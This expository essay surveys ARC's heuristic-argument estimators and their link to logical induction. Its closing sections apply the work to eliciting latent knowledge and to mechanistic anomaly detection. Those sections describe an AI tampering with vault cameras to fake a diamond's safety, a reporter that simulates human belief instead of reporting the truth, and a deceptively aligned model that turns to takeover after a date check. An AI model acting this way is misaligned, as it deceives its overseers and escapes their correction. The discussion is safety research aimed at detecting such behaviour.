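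They would also rather derive Cramér's $1/\ln n$ from something simpler than assume it. A number $x$ is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime $p$ divides a random number with probability $1/p$. Treating these events as independent gives

$$P(x \text{ is prime}) \;=\; \prod_{p < x}\left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right),$$

an equation that expresses the density of primes near $x$ in terms of the smaller primes. Christiano and colleagues solve it and get $1/\ln x$ to leading order. But if one puts the actual primes into the product, a theorem of Franz Mertens gives about $0.56/\ln x$, a little over half the right density. The events are not independent, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Once the primes up to $\sqrt{x}$ have failed to divide $x$, the larger ones below $x$ cannot divide it either. Stopping the product at $\sqrt{x}$ gives about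 $1.12/\ln x$, which is still 12 per cent too high. Banks and colleagues stop theirs near $x^{0.56}$, a cutoff they chose because it produces the density that the prime number theorem had already established. So even this basic case takes judgement that nobody has turned into a rule.

Christiano and colleagues tested how widely the existing models apply by sampling from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. Cramér's model justifies about 30 per cent, and the kind of argument used for Fermat's equation about 6 per cent. The rest needed ad hoc arguments, which is the best reason to want a general theory. The percentages are rough, as they acknowledge, because the same people invented the arguments and judged them without a formal standard.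 Number theory may also be unusually well suited to this kind of reasoning.

Two of their other examples have nothing to do with primes. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If one treats the inputs to each of its operations as independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a given input produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. The probability that at least one of the $2^{256}$ possible 256-bit inputs does so is then

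$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{1}{e} \;\approx\; 63\%.$$

The other example has 15 balls that start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The question is how likely most of them are to be on the left half after 20 seconds. An exact description needs 60 numbers, the position and velocity of every ball in two directions. If the balls are independent, one can instead follow the distribution of a single ball's four numbers, which would take no more work for $10^{20}$ gas molecules. This gives an answer very close to 50 per cent, but it overlooks the small chance that all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down the table, in which case they may never meet or cross the middle. After a long time, this possibility accounts for most of the remaining bias to the left.

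### From proof verifier to heuristic estimator

Mathematicians formalized proof by describing how to check one. A *proof verifier* is an efficient program $V(\varphi, \pi)$ that takes a statement φ and a proposed proof π. It outputs "true" if π proves φ, "false" if π disproves it, and "?" otherwise.

Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator* along the same lines. It is an efficient program that takes a statement φ and a set of heuristic arguments, written in some formal language, and outputs a probability:

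$$\tilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \in [0,1].$$

More generally, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is a best guess at any formally defined quantity $X$. In later papers, ARC writes this as $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)$. An estimator always returns a number, even when given no arguments.

For example, let $X$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimator would count each of the 20 digits as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and return 90. An argument that calculates √101 = 10.049875… replaces one 4.5 with a 5, and the estimate becomes 90.5. The sixth digits of √102 and √103 are 4 and 1, which bring the estimate to 90 and then 86.5. A logical inductor, by contrast, would have to learn from experience which heuristic arguments predict well.

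A program evaluates heuristic arguments, so people don't have to understand them. For this reason, Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, placed these arguments between formal verification, which requires certainty, and interpretability, the study of how to make neural networks' workings understandable to people.

An estimator has to combine several arguments because, unlike a proof, no single heuristic argument settles the question. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a network of $n$ points joined by arrows, each of which carries a number. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip that visits every point once, and its weight is the product of the numbers on its arrows. The task is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. There are $(n-1)!$ cycles of $n$ arrows each, so if $W$ is the average number on an arrow, a first guess is $S_0 = (n-1)!\,W^n$.

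One argument is that, because every cycle leaves each point exactly once, it is better to average the outgoing arrows point by point. This gives an estimate $S_{\text{out}}$, and the same argument for incoming arrows gives $S_{\text{in}}$. The two estimates can differ greatly. If all the numbers are positive, they can be combined by another use of the presumption of independence into $S_{\text{in}}S_{\text{out}}/S_0$, where $S_0$ is the first guess. For example, if one argument halves the first guess and the other triples it, the combined estimate is 1.5 times the first guess.

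This combined estimate did better than either argument alone on many kinds of network, but much worse than the first guess when a few arrows carried most of the weight. Christiano and colleagues traced the failure to a correlation they had overlooked. The calculation treats the arrows as random draws, and drawing the same arrow twice breaks both the outgoing and the incoming condition. Correcting for repeated draws typically made the estimate significantly better than either original argument.

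### Six properties of a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they want from any estimator. In the formulas below, Π stands for any list of arguments.

- *Constant expectations.* If $c$ is a constant, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(c, \Pi) = c$.
- *Linearity of expectation.* For constants $a$ and $b$, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX + bY, \Pi) = a\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) + b\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi)$.
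- *Respect for proofs.* Any proof that $X \geq 0$ has a counterpart $\pi_*$ among the heuristic arguments such that $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_*, \Pi) \geq 0$ for every Π.
- *Independence of irrelevant arguments.* If $\pi_*$ is irrelevant to $X$, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_*, \Pi) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi)$.
- *Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.* If Π and Π′ contain the same arguments, in whatever order and however often, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi')$.
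- *Presumption of independence.* If nothing in Π is a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(XY, \Pi) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi)\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi)$.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal because "irrelevant" and "a reason to think" have not been defined yet. Even so, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

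An estimator can easily satisfy some of these properties at the expense of others. For example, it could accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds and return the midpoint of the best bounds so far. This estimator respects proofs but violates linearity. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$, so its estimates add up to 2, even though the four products always add up to 1. The best attempt by Christiano and colleagues, an algorithm called cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs, because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a square.

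The six properties may not be enough either, because they concern how estimates fit together and don't directly require them to be close to the truth. ARC later looked for a condition that does, and its *Research update* describes a group of "accuracy" properties. The simplest is that an estimator's errors should average to zero over a distribution of similar quantities. ARC tested the idea on products of correlated bell-curve variables and on the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is very hard to compute. In both cases it met barriers even with small, simple sets of arguments, so it rejected accuracy.

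Christiano and colleagues also proposed a practical test. Take an informal argument that mathematicians find convincing, such as the one for twin primes, and let μ be the estimate of $X$ that it supports. An estimator passes if the argument has a formal version π that produces this estimate and keeps producing it whatever other arguments accompany π:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall\, \Pi \ni \pi: \quad \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) \approx \mu.$$

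The condition on Π rules out estimators that also accept spurious arguments. It works only where a big revision would be very surprising. For instance, arguments that change the estimated probability of an all-zero SHA-256 output by about $2^{-256}$ are easy to find, but one that changed it by $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in code-breaking. Since an estimator could pass any fixed list of examples by having the answers built in, Christiano and colleagues wanted to keep a private set of test cases.

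### A circuit with three inputs

They suggested starting with the simpler case of Boolean circuits, which combine bits using operations such as AND, OR and XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. They compared this task's role to that of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" that comes before the logic of general statements about all numbers.

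One of their examples has three input bits. It is equivalent to

$$C = A \text{ XOR } B, \qquad \begin{aligned} A &= (z_1 \text{ XOR } z_3) \text{ AND } (z_1 \text{ OR } z_2),\\ B &= (z_1 \text{ XOR } z_3) \text{ AND } (z_2 \text{ OR } z_3). \end{aligned}$$

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Each $z_i$ is 1 with probability 1/2, so the XOR gate at the start is 1 with probability 1/2 and each OR gate with probability 3/4. That makes the probability 3/8 for both $A$ and $B$. The output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which gives

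$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} \;=\; \tfrac{30}{64}.$$

Checking all eight inputs shows that the circuit outputs 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8. The estimate of 30/64 is nearly twice as high. All of the error comes from the last gate, since 3/8 is exactly right for both $A$ and $B$. $A$ and $B$ share the term $z_1$ XOR $z_3$, so they tend to be 1 together. They are both 1 with probability 16/64, whereas independence would give $(3/8)^2 = 9/64$, so their covariance is 7/64. The probability that exactly one of them is 1 is $P(A) + P(B) - 2P(A \text{ and } B)$, so an argument that accounts for the covariance lowers the estimate by $2 \times 7/64$, from 30/64 to the correct 16/64.

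A large circuit has too many possible correlations to track, so an argument can consist of advice about which ones matter. Nobody had a good rule for handling the rest. Given the correlation between each pair of three bits, for example, an estimator still needs a default for how often all three are 1. Christiano and colleagues thought the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments, compared with proofs, was extending the presumption of independence to such cases.

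### How valid arguments can mislead

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can lead further from the truth. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either +1 or −1, with no visible reason to favour either, so that the estimate of $A + B + C$ is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the estimate to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the earlier estimate was closer. Christiano and colleagues therefore left the requirement that every argument improve the estimate off their list.

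A single unlucky argument does limited harm, but someone who chooses which arguments to present can do much more harm. A sum of 10,000 such terms typically has a size of about 100, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of terms. A person who wants a high estimate could calculate and present only the terms that equal +1. About 5,000 correct calculations would then push the estimate to about 5,000.

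For infinite sums the problem may never go away. Christiano and colleagues consider

$$X = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^s}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < s < 1,$$

where each $f(x)$ is +1 or −1 without any pattern. The signs cancel well enough that $X$ is almost certainly finite. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones, so by selecting terms one can drive the estimate as high or as low as one likes, however many terms have already come to light.

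A debate between two people with opposite aims doesn't solve this. Suppose that a third of the values $f(x)$ are 2 and the rest are −1, which still average zero. One debater reveals the 2s in order, and the other reveals the −1s, one each per round. The 2s are rarer, so they come later in the sum and have smaller weights, but not small enough to make up for their size. After $k$ rounds the estimate is about

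$$\frac{2-2^s}{3^s}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^s},$$

which grows without limit although $X$ is finite. The debater with the more efficient arguments wins, whatever the truth is.

Proven bounds don't help either. Suppose $s = 2/3$, the values are again +1 and −1, and any total above 1 is replaced with 1 and any total below −1 with −1. If someone reveals terms that add up to −100, the estimate will be close to −1, because the unrevealed terms have a standard deviation of only about 1.9. Someone else can then reveal enough positive terms to bring the revealed total to +100, which moves the estimate close to 1, and the two can continue like this forever.

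A person who saw only positive terms would suspect that somebody had picked them. An estimator as Christiano and colleagues define it can't take this into account, because it receives the arguments without information about who selected them or why. They concluded that its output is a reasonable belief only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Their own test for estimators is stricter, because it requires the estimate to survive any set of misleading arguments. They thought this was still achievable because the problem seemed to be confined to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They wrote that if cherry-picking could do the same to arbitrary quantities, it would call the entire project into question.

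## What heuristic arguments keep and change from logical uncertainty

Logical induction and heuristic arguments address the same kind of uncertainty, but they differ on most other points.

| | Logical induction | Heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a probability | Every sentence of a formal language, every day | One formally defined quantity at a time, such as a circuit's average output |
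| What counts as evidence | Theorems, and the record of which trading strategies predicted them | Arguments about how the quantity follows from its definition |
| Standard of success | No efficient trader can exploit the prices | Coherence conditions, and agreement with arguments that mathematicians find convincing |
| Computing budget | Any finite amount per day, with guarantees only in the long run | An efficient program that answers when asked |
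| Intended use | A definition of good reasoning, for analysing future AI systems | Estimates of what a particular neural network does |

A heuristic estimator can run with little computation because it only turns the arguments it receives into an estimate. Someone else has to find good arguments. A logical inductor receives only theorems and has to find the patterns in them itself.

The two programmes also treat certainty differently. In logical induction and several other theories, including Christiano's 2014 proposal, a claim keeps a nonzero probability until it is disproved. The presumption of independence gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 and its negation probability 0, although neither has been proved. Christiano and colleagues question whether the older rule is a basic principle of reasoning, since it implies that any unrefuted claim might be true for no reason.

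### Induction and deduction

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described the main difference as between inductive and deductive reasoning. In their account, the older theories mostly concern coherence and induction, where induction means learning to predict $\varphi(n)$ from observing $\varphi(1), \dots, \varphi(n-1)$. A logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its price for the twin prime conjecture if someone wrote out the heuristic argument for it, because the argument isn't a proof. But if such arguments kept predicting well, traders who relied on them would make money and the inductor's prices would come to follow the arguments.

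The researchers use "deduction" to mean working forwards from a definition to its consequences. Suppose that a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. They accept that this is more convincing evidence of a high average output than a heuristic argument would be, because the argument may be missing something. But the samples don't show which feature of the circuit is responsible. If someone scrambled the circuit so that nobody could understand how it worked, sampling would still give the same estimate. An efficient proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it.

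The two kinds of reasoning can lead to very different numbers. Suppose we want to add up a function's values over $2^{256}$ inputs, and the default estimate for each value is 0. Someone calculates the values at 1,000 random inputs and finds that every one is 7. Inductive reasoning suggests that the other values are also 7, which gives a total of $7 \times 2^{256}$. Deductive reasoning changes only the 1,000 known terms, which moves the estimate from 0 to 7,000. Only the inductive estimate depends on how the person chose the inputs, so a deductive estimator can't discount a cherry-picked set of calculations.

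Nobody has turned this distinction into a definition. Banning randomness wouldn't capture it, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs provides the same kind of evidence as a randomly chosen list. Random sampling even meets the formal definition of a heuristic estimator.

Christiano and colleagues concentrated on deduction partly because researchers had put less work into formalising it. They also thought it very unlikely that one simple theory covers all reasoning about uncertain quantities. They hoped the deductive part would help explain why machine learning systems behave as they do, but they don't expect deduction to replace induction. They say that if twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, one should eventually stop betting on more of them, whatever the heuristic argument implies.

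### What makes a heuristic argument good

A defender of the older approach can ask what makes a heuristic argument good, if not its track record. A rule of proof is acceptable if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but even a valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. In logical induction, a strategy gains influence by predicting theorems before they are proved. ARC's 2022 test instead compares an estimator with arguments that mathematicians already find convincing. Mathematicians presumably trust those arguments in part because similar ones have worked before, so the test also seems to rely on induction from past success.

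Christiano and colleagues largely accept this. They compare people to a logical inductor that has noticed a type of reasoning that often predicts well. They aim to write down what such a reasoner has learned and leave the process of learning to others. They take the same view of a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true. Such a network might become a good heuristic estimator without anyone understanding how it makes its estimates. They also allow that theories of induction may help set the standards for judging an estimator.

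This division of labour is reasonable in number theory, where mathematicians can check against a long record of conjectures, but it is less reassuring for neural networks, because nobody has a comparable set of trusted arguments about them. A standard that didn't depend on mathematicians' judgement would answer the objection better.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a standard in the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The principle comes from Bayesian probability. For example, if a forecaster expects that tomorrow she will raise her estimate of the chance of rain on Sunday, she should raise it today.

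Their simplest version is *iterated estimation*. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a part of it. Then for every quantity $Y$,

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) \;=\; \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

For example, let $Y$ be the earlier sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120, which an estimator puts at 90.5 once it is given the calculation of √101. If it is then asked to predict what its estimate would be after it is also given the calculation of √102, it should again output 90.5, because it can't predict that digit without doing the calculation.

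A more demanding property, *error orthogonality*, concerns the error in an estimate of $Y$ based on all of Π. This error should appear uncorrelated with the estimate of any quantity $X$ based on part of Π. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π,

$$\mathbb{G}\Big(\big(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1) \;\Big|\; \Pi_2\Big) \;=\; 0.$$

Otherwise one could improve the estimate of $Y$ by adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$. The condition on Π₁ is essential. Let $X$ be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose that the estimate of $Y$ uses no arguments while the estimate of $X$ uses the calculation of √101. If the digit is high, the default estimate of 90 for $Y$ is probably too low. The left-hand side is 8.25, the variance of a random digit, but this doesn't show a flaw in the estimator, because its estimate of $Y$ didn't use the calculation.

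Logical inductors already have close counterparts of these properties. Today's price matches today's estimate of the future price, which resembles iterated estimation with time passing instead of arguments being added. Self-trust is closer to error orthogonality, because in the long run it rules out predictably overpricing the claims whose prices later rise.

In a logical inductor, both properties hold because traders could profit from any foreseeable correction. ARC has no similar general rule that implies them. An estimator could therefore satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by recognising questions about its own future output and returning its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues want the property to result from how an estimator handles every question. They don't know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to respect proofs.

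The properties are also hard to use in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from them is about the estimator's output on an expression that contains the estimator's program, so it doesn't determine what the estimator should output for a simple sum or product.

### Testing errors against a distribution

To avoid self-reference, the 2024 team replaced the outer estimator with a real average over a probability distribution $D$ of similar expressions. This led to the accuracy properties that ARC eventually rejected. The general version uses a *predictor* $X$, which is some number that one can calculate from each expression. An estimator is accurate with respect to $X$ if

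$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] \;=\; 0.$$

An estimate is accurate with respect to $X$ if adding a multiple of $X$ to it can't reduce its average squared error. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0. The estimate $3c_2$ has errors that average to zero, but it isn't accurate with respect to $c_1$, because adding $2c_1$ would make it equal $Y$.

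Linear regression seems a natural way to merge several heuristic arguments, with each argument's estimate as a predictor. It finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, which automatically gives an accurate estimator. But it requires knowing how strongly the predictors are correlated, and Christiano and colleagues proved that this can be very hard to calculate even for two simple arguments.

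Their example is the average product of $n$ correlated bell-curve variables, each with mean zero. A theorem of 1918 expresses this average as a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables, if $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of variables $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] \;=\; \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}.$$

With just twenty variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. An argument can consist of part of this sum, and clever grouping can make even a part with many terms quick to calculate.

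Suppose two arguments each supply one such part. If $D$ draws the covariances independently from a bell curve, the average product of the two partial sums equals the number of terms they share. Counting the shared terms can be as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which computer scientists believe no efficient program can do. If they are right, no efficient program can merge the arguments by linear regression. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient method can merge them accurately either.

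They did find a method that merges such arguments approximately. It draws random terms from one partial sum and checks how many belong to the other. Its running time can grow exponentially when the partial sums are almost identical. It is still unknown whether any efficient method always gives an approximately accurate result.

A second test produced a different difficulty. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products one can form by choosing one entry from each row and each column. For example, the table

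$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

has permanent $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. An estimate that respects only the rule about rows gives 10.5, one that respects only the rule about columns gives 12, and one that ignores both gives 12.5. The presumption of independence suggests combining them as $10.5 \times 12 / 12.5 = 10.08$, which is very close. This is the same formula that ARC had used for Hamiltonian cycles, but it isn't accurate in the new sense over any natural distribution the researchers know of.

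Linear regression on the same three estimates is accurate over tables of random, normally distributed entries, but it can give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. For example, a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight zeros has a permanent of 0, and its row and column estimates are also 0. Regression then subtracts a multiple of the third estimate and returns a negative number. The team found no natural way to fix this without losing accuracy.

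Christiano and colleagues saw the seemingly arbitrary choice of $D$ as perhaps the greatest limitation. Logical induction avoids this choice because its traders bet on an endless sequence of claims that the deductive process gradually settles, and this sequence provides a record. An estimator of a single quantity has no such record, so ARC had to invent a population of similar quantities to test it on. They still believe that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some version of the principle, but they had no satisfactory version to propose.

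### Linearity and respect for proofs on circuits

Two of ARC's original conditions, linearity and respect for proofs, have fared better. Neyman (2024), a co-author of both ARC papers, showed in the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that an efficient estimator can satisfy both when estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates for two versions of it, one with a chosen input fixed at 0 and one with that input fixed at 1.

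The estimator collects every inequality its arguments prove and adds equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed. It then uses a standard algorithm to find numbers that satisfy all these constraints. Finally, it fits a simple model of the circuit to those numbers and uses the model to answer the question, which keeps its answers about related circuits consistent.

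This is a real existence result, but it also shows how weak the two conditions are. Many sets of numbers usually satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. The centre of the permitted region would be a less arbitrary choice, but Neyman found that irrelevant information can move it. Suppose we know nothing about three circuits, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. We then add a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, and the inequalities that any such circuit must satisfy. These inequalities give no information about the first three circuits, yet the estimate for each of them rises to 14/25.

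Another natural requirement is that every estimate lie between 0 and 1. An argument can guarantee this for a particular circuit, but Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can guarantee it for all circuits while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. If efficient programs could solve every problem in PP, P would also equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

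Efficient estimators therefore involve a compromise much like the one in logical induction. A logical inductor's prices always lie between zero and a dollar, but the prices of related claims may add up correctly only in the long run. Neyman's estimator is always linear, but its probability estimates for some circuits can be below 0 or above 1.

### How close the relationship is

The best evidence that heuristic arguments research descends from logical uncertainty is that both fields address the same question and Christiano worked on it in both. In his 2014 MIRI report, he was already looking for consistency conditions that a limited reasoner could meet. Linearity and respect for proofs are the same kind of condition as Gaifman's coherence, since they require estimates to add up and to agree with what has been proved.

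Hahn gives each sentence of length $\ell$ a starting probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, and ARC's work has a similar bound. Christiano and colleagues expect that for every true sentence, some arguments will lead a good estimator to give it a probability above a small constant times $2^{-\ell}$. They reason that there are at most $2^\ell$ sentences of length $\ell$, so if an estimator is well calibrated, hardly any of those it rates far below $2^{-\ell}$ should be true. Hahn's bound applies before the reasoner has considered any evidence and ARC's applies after the estimator has considered all the arguments, but both account for the number of sentences of a given length.

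ARC's methods come from outside research on logical uncertainty. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues credited the presumption of independence to Tao. They gave logical uncertainty one paragraph in their survey of related research and didn't mention Christiano's 2014 report there. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues modelled their principle on the law of iterated expectations in ordinary probability theory and took the idea of accuracy from research on fairness in algorithms. They discussed logical induction only to contrast its inductive approach with their own, and didn't mention its theorems about future prices. Neyman places the circuit work in a tradition of theoretical computer science that studies what reasoners can achieve with limited computation and information.

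Heuristic arguments research takes a problem and some standards of coherence from logical uncertainty, but it uses none of logical induction's methods. So ARC can't rely on logical induction's guarantees, and its failure to find a good estimator isn't evidence against that theory.

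## How latent knowledge, anomalies and rare failures motivate the work

ARC took up heuristic arguments to solve an AI safety problem it had described about a year before its paper on the presumption of independence. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when the people asking can't check the answer.

### The diamond and the tampered camera

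In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's main part is a *predictor*, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

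Many of these sequences are too complicated to follow, so people can judge only the video. A sequence that keeps the diamond safe gets a high rating, but so does one that lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But they didn't want to rely on cameras, because a capable enough system might fool every camera, and because people would be in a permanent contest with a system that searches for ways to deceive them.

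Another way to detect tampering is to use the predictor itself. If it correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show, its internal calculations must somehow represent the hacking. This representation is a form of latent knowledge. Developers could add a *reporter*, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator*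 works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

Both reporters give the same answers on the training examples, so the loss does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel some examples, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Labelled examples of undetectable tampering would separate the two, but nobody can produce them.

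ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that tries to solve the problem without such labels. It compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a hacked camera only makes it look safe. The video is the same in both, so a human simulator must give the same answers in both. The entry proposed rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening, but a reporter's answers can depend on more than the video and still be false.

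Training might favour honest answers, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible, but the training method still failed ARC's usual standard because it could plausibly produce a human simulator. ARC later acknowledged that existing models don't pose hard versions of the problem, so the argument is about future systems. People who expect honest reporting to be easy to learn have less reason to want ARC's theory.

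### Checking whether a model acts for its usual reason

ARC's favoured solution works without the missing labels by examining how a prediction arises. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts from a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's output in these cases follows a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from one moment to the next.

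The next step is to find an explanation π of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. If the predictor contains a detailed simulation of physics, for example, π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. When the predictor shows a diamond on a new input, a program checks whether π accounts for this image too. ARC calls this procedure *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It needs heuristic arguments because nobody could expect to prove that the weights of a complex predictor make objects persist.

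Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image doesn't change, but it now depends on how well the thief copied the diamond, so π no longer applies. This is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave a matching arrangement behind. π also doesn't apply if the thief hacks the cameras instead, because they no longer pick up light from the diamond. Checking whether π applies doesn't require anyone to describe either trick in advance.

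A realistic explanation would combine many reasons, and it might give some weight to tampering even if no tampering occurred in the trusted cases. In the simplest version of ARC's test, $N$ separate reasons produce the image with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The developers choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the share due to bad reasons. A set $S$ of reasons is *plausibly good* if it accounts for nearly all of the effect:

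$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

The test flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90 per cent of cases, a guard stops a thief in 9.99 per cent, and tampering occurs in the remaining 0.01 per cent, with ε set to 0.1 per cent. A set without tampering still accounts for 99.99 per cent of the effect, so the test flags any image that tampering produces. A set without the guard accounts for too little, so the test accepts an image that appears because a guard stopped a thief.

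The same rule causes false alarms. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.05 per cent of the trusted cases, the test would treat a guard stopping a thief as tampering. ARC considered this problem severe when the trusted cases include no robberies, because the test might then flag any clever defence the system invents against a real thief.

ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops the thief, the diamond's safety causes both the normal image and the normal weight. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The revised test therefore checks whether the two sensors agree for the same reason as in the trusted cases, which is that the diamond is safe. That reason also explains their agreement after a clever defence, but not after tampering. ARC thought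 the idea plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

### Objections to anomaly detection

ARC hoped that the same method would catch deceptive alignment, since a model that switches from honest to dishonest answers should be using a different mechanism. In a 2023 interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised a possible counterexample. A model whose training ends on day 40 checks the date each day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over the world. The model follows one plan throughout, so it isn't obvious that anything anomalous happens on day 50.

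Xu replied that an explanation of the model's good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm. But Xu accepted that the detector might also raise an alarm when a harmless model sees the year 2024 for the first time.

False alarms are manageable as long as new inputs come from the same source as the trusted cases. After a million clean cases, an event that has never occurred should turn up only about once in a million inputs, so developers can flag everything new. This bound no longer holds when circumstances change. Filan gave the example of an AI in a military command that faces its first mutiny. A definition of "the same reasoning" broad enough to cover the AI's response may also cover a model that has always been waiting for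 a chance to take over. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, made the same point in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A scheming model that turns on its developers could be acting for its usual reason, which is to gain power in the long run. Matolcsi also imagined a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which nobody has used before, and an AI that defeats them with its own swarm. He found it hard to believe that any definition would count this as normal and tampering as abnormal. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in cases this outlandish, but Matolcsi expected them whenever a thief used a new type of drill. Without a working algorithm, they could not settle the disagreement.

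By then ARC had another proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest system's actions may let the thief succeed, but the cameras will agree that the diamond is gone. Deleting half of a tampering system's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this clever but had several doubts. A system could hire people to do all the tampering, and deleting half of the steps it took to hire them wouldn't usually produce a mixed picture. An honest system might also have to protect the cameras from a thief trying to hack them. Deleting half of its actions would leave some cameras unprotected, so the test would flag the honest system. ARC had no answer to this case. Matolcsi also couldn't see why heuristic arguments would be especially useful for the proposal, since one can try deleting actions without them.

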